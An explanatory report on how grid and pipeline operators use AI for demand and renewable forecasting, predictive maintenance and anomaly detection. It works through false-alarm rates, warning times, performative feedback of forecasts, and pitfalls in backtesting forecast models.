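# Reliability and supervision of AI in energy operations: forecasting, predictive maintenance and anomaly detection

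## How energy operators use forecasts, maintenance predictions and anomaly alerts

Electricity, gas and pipeline companies use AI models mainly for three jobs. Some models forecast how much energy customers will use and how much wind and solar farms will produce. Others support predictive maintenance, which means servicing equipment when data suggest that a failure is coming, instead of on a fixed schedule. A third group detects anomalies, which are readings that depart from a learned or calculated pattern of normal behaviour. A person usually makes the final decision to start a power station, send out a repair crew or shut down a pipeline, but the model has already influenced what that person looks at and how much time they have left to act.

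Many of these decisions are made by a system operator, which is the organisation or the person on shift that keeps a power grid or pipeline within safe limits in real time. The models run in or alongside operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, so an error there can affect a valve or a circuit breaker.

### Why supply and demand must match at every moment

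The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so power stations have to produce it at the moment customers use it. Grid frequency shows whether supply matches demand. All the generators on one connected grid turn in step, producing a frequency of 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; a surplus makes it rise. Large swings can damage turbine blades. At very low frequency, automatic relays cut off whole groups of customers to keep the rest of the system from collapsing.

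Several layers of control correct a mismatch between supply and demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops and enforces reliability standards, gives approximate times for them in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021). For the first 12 seconds or so after a large generator fails, the momentum of the other spinning machines slows the fall in frequency without any action from the control room. Between about 10 and 60 seconds, governors, which work like the cruise control in a car, raise the output of the remaining generators. From one to ten minutes, central software and dispatchers bring the frequency back to normal. After that, and for hours if necessary, staff bring in replacement capacity.

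Operators cover forecast errors and sudden losses with reserve, which is generating or demand-reducing capacity kept ready for that purpose. They also follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid always be able to withstand the loss of its most important generator or line. After such a loss, according to FERC, operators generally have no more than 30 minutes to get the system into a state where it could withstand the next one.

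Gas operators have more time to correct an imbalance. Gas compresses, so a pipeline holds a buffer, and inflow and outflow can often differ for hours before the pressure leaves its safe range. The urgent event on a pipeline is a leak or a rupture.

### The working day of a control room

Staff forecast demand, wind and sunshine for each hour of the following day and schedule which power stations will run. On the day, they dispatch the running stations, which means telling them every few minutes how much to produce, because the forecast is never exactly right. Throughout, they monitor frequency, voltages and line loading, and respond when something breaks.

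Grid operators' main tool is the energy management system, the control-room software that collects grid measurements, raises alarms and runs security calculations. Measurements typically arrive every two to six seconds. One basic calculation shows whether an operator's own area is in balance. In NERC's example, an area has agreed to import 300 megawatts (MW) but is importing 310, so it is 10 MW short. The grid frequency is 60.01 hertz, slightly high, and the area's share of the correction is to generate 5 MW less. The sum is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more, even though the grid as a whole has a little too much power. The software repeats this calculation at least every six seconds and signals power stations to raise or lower their output.

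Operators need only a few good measurements to balance supply and demand, but many more to know whether every line is safe, and some of those will be missing, late or wrong. A program called the state estimator combines them into one consistent estimate of the grid's condition. It searches for the set of voltages across the network that best fits all the readings at once, given the laws of electrical flow, and this can reveal a meter whose reading is inconsistent with those around it. The energy management system then uses the estimate to simulate the loss of each important line or generator in turn and lists the losses that would overload something else, so errors in the estimate lead to errors in the list.

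Operators rely on alarms because no one can watch thousands of readings. Alarm software checks for values beyond a limit and for breakers that have opened, and operators come to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. That assumption is reliable only while the software works. An alarm system in Ohio, which did not use AI, had failed during the events that led to the North American blackout of August 2003.

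NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 events, reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019, in which companies lost parts of their energy management systems. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an industry body, used a limited survey to rank 11 functions by priority for operating after such a loss. Voice links took the first two places, state estimation came eighth, and forecasting of demand and wind came last. That order suits an emergency of a few hours, when the existing schedule still roughly holds, but it would make less sense on the afternoon before the operating day, when there is no schedule yet.

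### From a demand forecast to a running power station

Operators use a day-ahead demand forecast to decide which generators will be running and connected to the grid in each hour of the next day, a decision called unit commitment. According to the *Energy Markets Primer* (2024), they want just enough capacity for reliability. They have to choose early because, although a gas turbine can start within minutes, a steam plant may need several hours.

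ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, normally started its reliability study for the next day at 14:30, according to its procedure manual (ERCOT, 2009). Staff at a dedicated desk in the control room made sure that enough generators would be running. The 14:30 start left a little over 24 hours before the next day's early-evening peak, ample time to change the plan. An operator loses options one by one as the peak approaches, and once it is too late to warm up a steam plant, only gas turbines, batteries, imports and reserve remain.

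In the Energy Systems Integration Group's *A Day in the Life of a System Operator*, an ERCOT planning director recalls 20 June 2023, when the day-ahead forecast put demand above 80,000 MW for only the second time in ERCOT's history. An error of, say, 3 per cent on such a day would be 2,400 MW, more than the output of two average US nuclear reactors. If the forecast is too high, customers pay for unneeded plants. A forecast that is too low leaves the operator starting the evening with part of the reserve already committed, so a generator failure that the grid would normally withstand becomes dangerous.

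Operators subtract forecast wind and solar output from forecast demand to estimate how much other power stations must supply, so errors in these forecasts can add up. Batteries complicate the estimate. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that predict how much charge the grid's batteries will hold two hours, a day and a week ahead.

### From a failure score to a work order

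Most large transformers, which step voltage up or down between parts of the grid, are immersed in insulating oil. When the insulation overheats or arcs, it releases gases that dissolve in the oil. A failure model can combine gas readings with temperature, loading, age and repair history into a score, such as the chance of failure within a year. The simplest version that ERCOT mentions is a decision tree, which uses a series of if-then questions about past data to determine whether the transformer needs maintenance.

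An engineer then compares the score with those of other transformers, perhaps asks for a fresh oil sample, and issues a work order, which names the equipment, the job, the crew and the date. Taking a transformer out of service weakens the grid during the work, so the system operator has to agree to the date. The process usually takes weeks or months, which leaves time to question a high score. A low score is harder to question because crews are scarce and a transformer near the bottom of the ranking may get no visit.

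*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes a fictional company that wants a model to give 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator, with rare false alarms. The company also wants 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. Thirty days is enough to book a crew and plan an outage, but not to replace a large transformer, which can take a year or more to build and deliver. The only risk mentioned in the case is that the company might replace equipment too early. A failure that the model misses would show up only indirectly, as downtime.

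### From an alert to a shutdown

Leak-detection software on an oil pipeline compares the volume going in with the volume coming out, adjusted for pressure and temperature, and raises an alert if a gap persists. Starting a pump or switching a valve also disturbs pressure and flow, so the readings may resemble a leak for a few minutes. The person on shift has to decide within those minutes whether to stop the pumps and close the valves or keep the line running while colleagues check. Waiting may lead to a larger spill, but a needless shutdown interrupts deliveries, and the restart disturbs the readings again.

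With turbines, the time available for a decision varies more. A protection system automatically stops a turbine that exceeds fixed limits for speed or vibration. An anomaly model is meant to detect trouble well below those limits, such as a bearing temperature that is acceptable in itself but unusual for the current load. One common design, the autoencoder, learns to compress normal readings into a few numbers and reconstruct the originals from them. It reconstructs readings unlike its training data poorly, and a large enough error triggers an alert. Plant staff may then have minutes, days or weeks to decide whether to keep running, reduce the load or shut down. If they shut down, the system operator loses a generator it was counting on.

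Someone has to set how large a mismatch triggers an alert. Two measures of the result are the false alarm rate, which is the share of healthy cases the detector flags, and precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. When real failures are rare, a detector can have a low false alarm rate and still have low precision. CISA warns that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

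### How much the software may do

A company can give a model that monitors a turbine one of four levels of autonomy. The model can show information, such as that a bearing is hotter than expected. It can recommend an action, such as halving the load. It can prepare the command and wait for a person to approve it. Or it can carry out the command without approval.

Energy operators already let some systems act without approval. Relays open circuit breakers faster than anyone could react, and balancing software adjusts power stations throughout the day. Operators accept both in large part because they follow rules that engineers wrote and can read. For AI, CISA mainly distinguishes between passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a company's normal process for approving changes, and active systems, which influence control directly, so problems can escalate before operators notice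 them. It advises limiting active control unless a person is involved.

Approval is a safeguard only if the person approving has the time and the means to disagree. Someone reviewing a transformer score usually has both, but someone handling a leak alert may have time for only one phone call. Scheduling software uses demand forecasts as inputs, even though they are classed as information only, and whoever approves the finished schedule is poorly placed to redo the forecast.

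### Statistics, machine learning and language models

Conventional statistics describes the relation between variables with a formula and stated assumptions, such as a fixed number of extra megawatts of demand for each degree of heat. In machine learning, an algorithm finds the relation in data, including relations too complex for a simple formula. The boundary is not sharp. CISA counts regression, the fitting of such formulas, as traditional statistics, while ERCOT lists linear regression under machine learning. The label probably matters less to an operator than whether an engineer can tell from the model itself how it will behave in new conditions. An engineer can often do this with a short formula, but mostly has to run tests when a model combines hundreds of decision trees.

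Language-model assistants generate text in response to written requests, and the same request can produce different answers. CISA places them mainly on the business side, working on data exported from operational technology, and writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". ERCOT concedes that they are poorly adapted to physical principles and lack safety guardrails, but it lists recommending emergency actions, such as cutting off customers, among their possible uses. The two positions are compatible if a person makes the decision, but someone under pressure may not really check the recommendation.

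### What reliance on a model can do

Three problems recur with all of these tools. Drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the data a model receives differ from its training data. For example, a demand model trained before rooftop solar panels became common will misjudge demand on sunny afternoons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the system does not flag even when other evidence points to it. The out-of-the-loop problem is a loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor automation, and the loss becomes apparent when they must take over.

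Shadow running and fallbacks give companies some protection against model failures. Shadow running means running a model on live data without letting its output influence operations, so that engineers can compare the output with what happened. A fallback is the simpler tool or manual procedure that takes over when a model fails or is switched off. It helps little if staff have forgotten how to use it.

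Before an operator may rely on a forecast or detector for a particular decision, the supplier or the company's own engineers must show more than good average accuracy. A forecast with a small average error may still be badly wrong on the one evening when reserve capacity is low, and a leak detector that is nearly always right may give its warning too late to act on.

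## What calculation shows about false alarms, lead time and feedback

An engineer can work out a good deal about a forecast or a detector from a few numbers before anyone tests it. Calculation shows what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether a particular utility's transformers or customers fit them, so the assumptions need as much attention as the results.

### Rare failures and false alarms

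Suppose a utility owns 1,000 transformers and 10 of them (1 per cent) will fail within a year. A detector flags 95 per cent of the units that will fail and 5 per cent of the healthy ones. (These figures are invented for illustration.) On average, it will flag 9.5 of the failing units and 49.5 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms are correct, which is a precision of 16 per cent.

A supplier could truthfully call this detector 95 per cent accurate. But a useless detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate, because 990 of the 1,000 transformers are healthy.

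In general, if p is the share of units that will fail, s the share of those that the detector catches and r the false alarm rate, then

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × r).

When p is small, false alarms from the large healthy group far outnumber correct alarms. If the utility used the same detector only on old transformers, 5 per cent of which will fail, precision would rise to 50 per cent. Among new units with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, it would drop below 4 per cent. Precision measured in one fleet is therefore a poor guide to precision in another, even if the detector works equally well in both. To reach 50 per cent precision in the original fleet, the supplier would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

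Whether a precision of 16 per cent is good enough depends on what operators do after an alarm. An engineer who picked 59 transformers at random would find 0.6 failing units on average, so the detector is 16 times better than chance. That easily justifies taking oil samples from all 59 flagged units, but not replacing them all. A second test of the same quality on the flagged units would leave about 9 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones, raising precision to 78 per cent, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. Two models trained on the same gas readings would probably flag many of the same healthy transformers.

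Continuous monitoring produces many false alarms even when the false alarm rate is low. If software checks 500 sensors every ten minutes, it makes 72,000 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, staff receive 72 false alarms a day, or one every 20 minutes. If one real fault occurs each month, staff receive more than 2,000 false alarms for every real fault.

The daily average of 72 false alarms holds even when sensors err together, but the alarms then come in bursts. A heatwave might set off dozens within an hour. A common remedy is to alert staff only after two abnormal readings in a row. With independent errors, that would cut the total to about one false alarm a fortnight but delay alerts by ten minutes. It would not filter out false alarms from a badly calibrated sensor, which will be wrong both times.

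### Why the best forecast for scheduling is a quantile

A demand forecast that is too low usually costs more than one that is too high by the same amount. Suppose each MW of demand above the scheduled supply costs c_under, because the operator must buy emergency power, and each scheduled MW that nobody uses costs c_over. Let F be the probability that demand stays at or below the scheduled supply.

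Now consider adding one more MW. With probability 1 − F customers will need it, and it saves c_under. With probability F they will not, and it wastes c_over. Adding it pays as long as (1 − F) × c_under is greater than F × c_over. The operator should stop where the two are equal, which gives

F = c_under / (c_under + c_over).

Statisticians call this level of demand a quantile. If both kinds of error cost the same, F is one half and the operator should schedule for the median, the level that demand is as likely to exceed as not. If a shortage costs $900 per MW each hour and a surplus costs $100, F is 0.9, so the operator should schedule enough to cover demand nine times out of ten. If forecast errors also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the best schedule is about 1,280 MW above the median forecast. The expected cost of errors is then about $176,000 an hour, compared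 with $399,000 when scheduling for the median.

Average error is a poor way to choose between models. Suppose two invented models forecast demand over 100 evenings. Model A is wrong by 500 MW every evening, half the time too high and half the time too low. Model B is wrong by 200 MW on 98 evenings and 5,000 MW too low on the other two. B has the lower average error, 296 MW against 500 MW. But if the operator keeps 2,000 MW of reserve, A never causes a shortage, while B leaves the grid 3,000 MW short twice.

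Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large misses more weight and would rank A higher. But it scores a forecast 5,000 MW too high the same as one 5,000 MW too low, and only a forecast that is too low can leave customers without power.

The quantile rule assumes that each missing MW costs the same. In practice, reserve covers the first few hundred fairly cheaply, but once it runs out the operator has to cut customers off. The rule also needs a reliable estimate of rare outcomes. Only three or four evenings a year exceed the 99th percentile, so a model's 99 per cent forecast rests on very little evidence unless the records go back many years, and older records may no longer describe the grid.

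Safety margins for different forecasts do not simply add up. If forecast errors have standard deviations of 1,000 MW for demand, 800 MW for wind and 600 MW for solar, three separate 90 per cent margins total about 3,080 MW. If the errors are independent, one joint margin of 1,810 MW gives the same 90 per cent protection. The smaller margin may fall short on a hot, still evening, when the weather raises demand and lowers wind output together. It is therefore safer for a forecaster to supply the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities than a single number that already includes a margin. A scheduler who does not know about that margin may add another.

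### The time left to act

An alert is useful only if staff can check it and finish acting on it before the damage occurs. The time to spare is the warning time minus the time needed to check and act.

In another example with invented figures, a turbine bearing is failing. Staff need 15 minutes to compare the alert with other sensors and 20 minutes to reduce the load and stop the machine. A detector that gives 40 minutes' warning leaves them 5 minutes to spare. With only 25 minutes' warning, the bearing fails 10 minutes before they can finish.

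Late alerts are often more accurate because the signs of a failure get clearer as it approaches. Suppose an early detector catches 80 per cent of failures and raises ten false alarms a year, while a late one catches 95 per cent and raises two. One failure is due each year and would cost $1 million, and each false alarm costs $5,000 to check. The early detector saves a net $750,000 a year. The late one is better on both measures of accuracy, but its alerts come too late to prevent any failures, so it loses $10,000 a year.

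That comparison assumes staff take 15 minutes to check an alert. If they trusted the late detector enough to check its alerts in 5 minutes, they would stop the turbine just in time, and the detector would be worth $940,000. Higher precision can therefore shorten the response, but it does so by weakening the human check.

Average warning times can mislead as well. If the late detector gave 25 minutes' warning of half the failures and 45 minutes' warning of the rest, the average would be the 35 minutes that staff need, but the warning would still come too late for half the failures.

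False alarms also reduce the time available. At 15 minutes each, 72 false alarms a day take 18 hours to check. One person on duty would be busy three quarters of the time, so a new alert would often have to wait. If alerts arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 22.5 minutes, which would turn the early detector's 5 spare minutes into a shortfall of 17.5 minutes.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, recommend setting alarm thresholds as an explicit trade-off between missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. Their conceptual paper is about AI agents that run operations, and it does not measure any of the four. The queue shows why they need to be set together.

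The same subtraction applies to forecasts. A forecast issued three hours before the peak will normally be more accurate than the day-ahead forecast, but it comes too late for a steam plant that needs six hours to start.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The calculations so far assume that a forecast has no effect on demand. That assumption fails if customers see the forecast and respond to it, for instance by switching off machinery when they expect a peak. Let f be the published forecast and y the demand that follows. In the simplest model,

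y = a − b × f,

where a sets the general level of demand and b is the strength of the response. If b is 0.5, each extra gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) in the forecast removes half a gigawatt of demand. Suppose that the forecaster retrains after each outcome and publishes the latest y as the next f.

Only one forecast, f = a / (1 + b), comes true when published. Each retraining multiplies the difference between the forecast and this value by −b, so the error changes sign every time, shrinking if b is less than 1 and growing if b is greater than 1. The table shows an invented case in which the forecast that comes true is always 50 GW and the forecaster starts at 54 GW.

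| Published forecast (GW) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Second | 48.0 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Third | 51.0 | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Fourth | 49.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Fifth | 50.3 | 54.0 | 58.3 |

The forecasts converge when b is below 1, alternate forever when it equals 1, and swing more and more widely when it is above 1. The forecaster has made no technical mistake in any of these cases, since each new forecast fits the latest data perfectly. In reality, the swings would stop growing once customers had no more demand to shift.

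Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences its own outcome. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ how sharply the training error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of that error can change. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge. For a single number and squared error, γ equals β and ε is b, which gives the threshold of 1 in the table.

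One of their examples has no stable forecast. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A peak warning would behave like this if everyone acted on it. Customers would cut their demand and prevent the peak, so the retrained model would predict no peak the next day. Nobody would then cut demand, and the peak would return.

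Perdomo and colleagues point out that performative feedback can look like ordinary drift in the data, and the usual response to drift is to retrain more often. An operator who confuses the two may therefore only make the swings faster.

A forecaster can stop the swings in the b = 1.2 case by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the new outcome. The forecasts are then 54, 49.6 and 50.04. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses another method, a penalty δ that pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then converges if the feedback strength is below 1 + δ. With b = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 is enough for convergence, but the resulting forecast is useless as it stands because it settles at 41 GW while actual demand settles at 61 GW.

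Hardt also shows how to correct for this by estimating the strength of the feedback from two successive retrainings. Without a penalty, the first three forecasts in the last column are 54, 45.2 and 55.76. The changes are −8.8 and +10.56, and their ratio is −1.2. From this ratio, the forecaster can calculate the right value, 50, and publish it at once. The method requires a and b to stay the same. Weather changes demand from day to day, and Hardt shows that when conditions change, the ratio no longer measures only the feedback.

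Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, found a similar threshold for electricity prices. In the simplest version of their model, the operator forecasts that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the most expensive unit of supply needed. Customers adjust their demand to the price, and that demand becomes the next forecast. A high price therefore lowers demand, which lowers the next price and raises demand again.

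The market is stable if its relative price elasticity stays below 1 at every price. This elasticity is the percentage change in demand caused by a 1 per cent price change, divided by the percentage change in supply, ignoring signs. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts demand by 0.2 per cent and raises supply by 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.4, and each swing is about 40 per cent as large as the one before.

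Even below the threshold, random disturbances are a bigger problem as the ratio rises. The upper bound on volatility that Roozbehani and colleagues derive is ten times as high at a ratio of 0.95 as at 0.5. In one of their simulated days, with a new price every five minutes, prices were 51 times as volatile as in a market without real-time pricing.

A market can remain stable with a ratio above 1, as one of the paper's examples does with a ratio of 2. In the simulations, more elaborate forecasts based on several past values could damp small disturbances up to a ratio of about 3, but they could not stabilize the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded 1.05. The model leaves out congested lines and limits on generating capacity, and it assumes that there is always enough reserve.

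### When many devices follow the same signal

The value of b rises with the number of customers or devices that respond in the same way. A response that helps the grid at a small scale can therefore overshoot at a larger one.

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for Belgium, where the grid operator publishes a price every minute to encourage companies to correct imbalances. The simulated batteries received the price after a delay. They charged or discharged at full power whenever it crossed a threshold, without allowing for their own effect on it. With market data from 2023, 200 MW of such batteries cut balancing costs by about 12.5 per cent. The saving shrank as more batteries were added, and from 450 MW the added batteries raised costs.

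The power imbalance swung back and forth from minute to minute, but the swings largely cancelled out in the 15-minute averages that determine what companies pay. Battery owners still made a profit even where they raised the operator's costs, so they had no financial reason to stop. The simulation leaves out reserve shared across borders, which might absorb some of the swings.

Falling profit was a stronger deterrent to identical battery schedules in *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets. In one test, households all charged their batteries from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharged them from 18:00 to 22:00. As more households did this, the midday price rose and the evening price fell, and the schedule began to lose money at 210 to 240 households. A company that tested such a strategy for one household, or on past prices, would overestimate the strategy's earnings.

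Large consumers in Texas pay for transmission according to how much power they use during four summer peaks, and some pay specialist firms to predict when those peaks will occur. In *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the charge at about $67,000 per megawatt-hour in 2023. They simulated that year's peak day with 5,000 MW of flexible demand. Consumers cut the peak by 2.15 per cent on average when they reacted only to what the others had just done, and by 5.53 per cent when they reacted to the average of the others' past behaviour.

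In the worst case, instant reactions raised the peak by 1.08 per cent. This happened when no consumer could go more than 20 per cent above its average use, which left little room to spread the shifted demand. The simulated consumers were identical and could change their use without cost or delay, so real consumers would probably synchronise less.

Feedback can also push a forecast further in the same direction. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how an optimistic forecast could prompt automated energy purchases that other trading agents then copy, driving the price up further. In the linear model, this corresponds to a negative b, and when b is below −1 the forecast diverges in one direction without oscillating. The paper's account is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

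The most important counter-evidence comes from simulations in which prices respond to demand. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of them with electric cars that charged when power was cheapest. With prices fixed in advance, the cars all charged in the same few hours and the local peak rose by 260 per cent. When charging raised the price, their charging spread out and the peak rose by 5 per cent. Both figures allow for the extra electricity the cars use. Of 38 earlier simulations Hirth reviewed, 34 had fixed the prices, so many of them probably exaggerate the problem. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) found a similar difference for home batteries, which regularly created new national peaks under fixed prices but flattened national demand when prices could respond.

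However, Hirth's model calculates the equilibrium directly and assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how their customers will respond. Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. The retraining example with b = 1.2 also has an equilibrium, at 50 GW, but a forecaster who follows the latest outcome never reaches it. A low equilibrium peak therefore does not rule out large swings on the way there.

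A national price does not prevent higher peaks in every neighbourhood either. If only a quarter of local grids had that many cars, the price would respond less and the peak in those grids would rise by about three quarters. Five of the six studies of real households in Hirth's review found new peaks, and four of those five studies involved tariffs with cheap hours fixed in advance.

### What damps feedback in real grids

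Most customers never see a demand forecast or a wholesale price, which is probably the strongest source of damping. If the customers who do respond would overshoot on their own, with b = 3, but account for only a tenth of demand, b for the whole grid is 0.3. Roozbehani and colleagues also conclude that real-time pricing for a small share of customers would not seriously destabilise a grid. This damping weakens as more batteries and cars respond automatically.

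Limits on how fast demand or supply may change also help, because they spread a response over time. The *LFC Annual Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists such limits among the measures against regular frequency swings. In 2025, the frequency of the continental European grid was outside its standard range for 13,922 minutes, which was within the target of 15,000 and fewer than in either of the two previous years. This suggests that oscillations are not growing rapidly across the continent, but a yearly total cannot show brief or local oscillations, or what causes them.

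Operators can also change the signal. Zhang and colleagues suggest publishing smoothed probabilities of a peak, so that consumers do not all react to the latest update. Giving different consumers different forecasts would help for the same reason.

Withholding information is a less obvious remedy. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information close to real time*, note that companies respond to expected prices even where the rules forbid it. Without timely data, mainly large companies with good forecasts of their own can help, while other companies' responses become closer to guesswork. European rules require operators to publish the system's imbalance within 30 minutes, whereas Belgium publishes a price every minute.

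Shadow running cannot reveal this feedback, because nobody outside the test sees the new model's forecast or responds to it. The value of b is zero until the operator starts to use or publish the forecast. From then on, the operator needs to record each published forecast alongside the demand that followed, because demand figures alone are not enough to estimate b.

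## Tests of demand, wind and solar forecasting models

Engineers usually measure the size of a model's forecast errors with a backtest. They give the model only the data that a forecaster would have had on some past day, let it forecast the following hours and compare the forecast with what happened. They repeat this for every day in the test.

Engineers first split the data by date. The model learns from the oldest part, the training period. Engineers use the next part, the validation period, to choose settings such as how many past hours the model takes as input. The most recent part is the test period, which should play no role in any earlier choice. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) used about three and a half years of hourly data for training, six months for validation and one year for testing.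 A random split would make the test too easy, because the training data would include the hours just before and after each test hour.

A forecast's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its horizon, the time between issuing the forecast and the hour it describes. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting*, tested five neural networks on six US grids. The best one for Texas, PatchTST, had an average error of 2.85 per cent over the next 24 hours and 5.13 per cent over the next week.

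### Error measures and baselines

Let y be the actual demand in an hour, ŷ the forecast and n the number of hours in the test. Most studies use one or more of these measures:

- mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ|
- root mean square error: RMSE = √[(1/n) × Σ (y − ŷ)²]
- mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / y

Suppose hourly demand is 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 MW over four hours, and the forecast misses by 400, 600, 400 and 3,000 MW. The MAE is 1,100 MW, the RMSE 1,556 MW and the MAPE 2.75 per cent. The gap between the MAE and the RMSE comes almost entirely from the one large miss.

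A drawback of percentage errors for grid operators is that the same shortfall counts least at peak demand. A miss of 1,000 MW is 5 per cent when demand is 20,000 MW but only 2 per cent when it is 50,000 MW. For solar farms, the MAPE is undefined when the data include nights, because it divides each error by the actual output, which is then zero. Hong and Lee instead divide the mean absolute error by the average output. Engineers average the signed errors to get the bias, which shows whether a forecast tends to be too high or too low.

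An error of 3 per cent may be excellent on one grid and poor on another, so a good test includes a simple baseline. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods with a baseline on forecasts for the next four days. The baseline was the demand at the same hour on the last day of the same type (workday, Saturday, or Sunday and holiday). For the grid of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the best method's average error was 59.6 per cent below the baseline's. The reduction was 42.3 per cent for 200 local feeders and 23.3 per cent for 287 individual customers, whose habits do not average out as they do across a state.

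The best model for the state grid was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its error was 8.3 per cent lower than the best non-Transformer model's. An older kind of network would therefore have cut the baseline error by about 56 per cent, so most of the improvement did not require a Transformer.

### Calibrated probabilities

Operators who schedule for a quantile, as the costs of shortage and surplus require, need probabilities as well as a single number. A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, about 30 per cent of the hours given a 30 per cent chance of exceeding some level should exceed it. The forecast should also be sharp, meaning that its range of likely outcomes is narrow, because a forecast that gave the long-run average probability every day could be calibrated but useless for planning tomorrow.

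Some scores reward both qualities. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for a whole range of outcomes:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

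where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least the actual value y and 0 otherwise. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

A forecast can be well calibrated overall but unreliable in extreme conditions, and a one-year test may include only two or three heatwaves to check it against.

### When a test includes information from the future

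Leakage occurs when a test gives a model information that nobody would have had when making the forecast. The most common example in energy forecasting is probably the use of recorded temperatures instead of the temperatures forecast at the time. Researchers often do this because recorded temperatures are easy to download, whereas old weather forecasts are harder to find.

Kaljevic and colleagues measured the effect on data from an unnamed North American utility. They used Chronos-2, a general-purpose time-series model pretrained on data from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. They also fine-tuned it on the utility's data. The table shows its day-ahead error alongside that of TimesNet, a network trained only on the utility's data.

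| Temperature data for the forecast day | Chronos-2, fine-tuned (MAPE) | TimesNet (MAPE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.69% | 3.14% |
| Actual temperature | 1.99% | 2.24% |
| Temperature with moderate errors | 2.58% | 2.47% |
| Temperature with errors five times as large | 5.62% | 5.33% |

Giving Chronos-2 the actual temperatures cut its error by 26 per cent, but moderate errors in the temperature data removed five sixths of that gain. A utility that tested both models with actual temperatures would choose Chronos-2, even though TimesNet did better with imperfect temperature forecasts. With very poor temperature data, both models did much worse than with none.

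The drop could be larger or smaller in a real control room. Kaljevic and colleagues based the moderate errors on a simple statistical model of temperature and drew them independently for each hour. Real weather errors persist. For example, a cold front that arrives three hours late makes the forecast wrong in the same direction for several hours. *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) criticises the use of both perfect weather data and independent errors, and tests solar forecasts with weather errors that carry over from one hour to the next.

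Leakage has other sources too. Hertel and colleagues assume that demand readings arrive immediately, although in practice they may take hours or days, and they acknowledge that the forecast errors they report may be unrealistically low. They also found that the training data for Chronos-2 included the older part of their customer data. Chronos-2 had the lowest average error on those customers, but this result does not measure its accuracy on unfamiliar series.

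### Average accuracy and the worst hours

The evidence for machine learning comes from comparisons like these, and on average it is strong. Kaljevic and colleagues found that Chronos-2, even without fine-tuning, beat four networks trained on local data for all three grids when no model had weather data for the forecast day. The comparison somewhat favoured Chronos-2, which could use far more past data than the one week the local networks received. Hertel and colleagues found that Chronos-2 barely beat their simple baseline when limited to a week of past data.

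On the Baden-Württemberg grid, Chronos-2 was the best model for horizons of two to six hours, but over four days its average error was much larger than that of the best locally trained networks. It was weak around holidays, forecasting too much demand for 24 December 2024, which is not an official holiday, and failing to return to normal levels after the New Year break. Adding data on school holidays and long weekends helped, but the networks trained on the grid's own history still did better.

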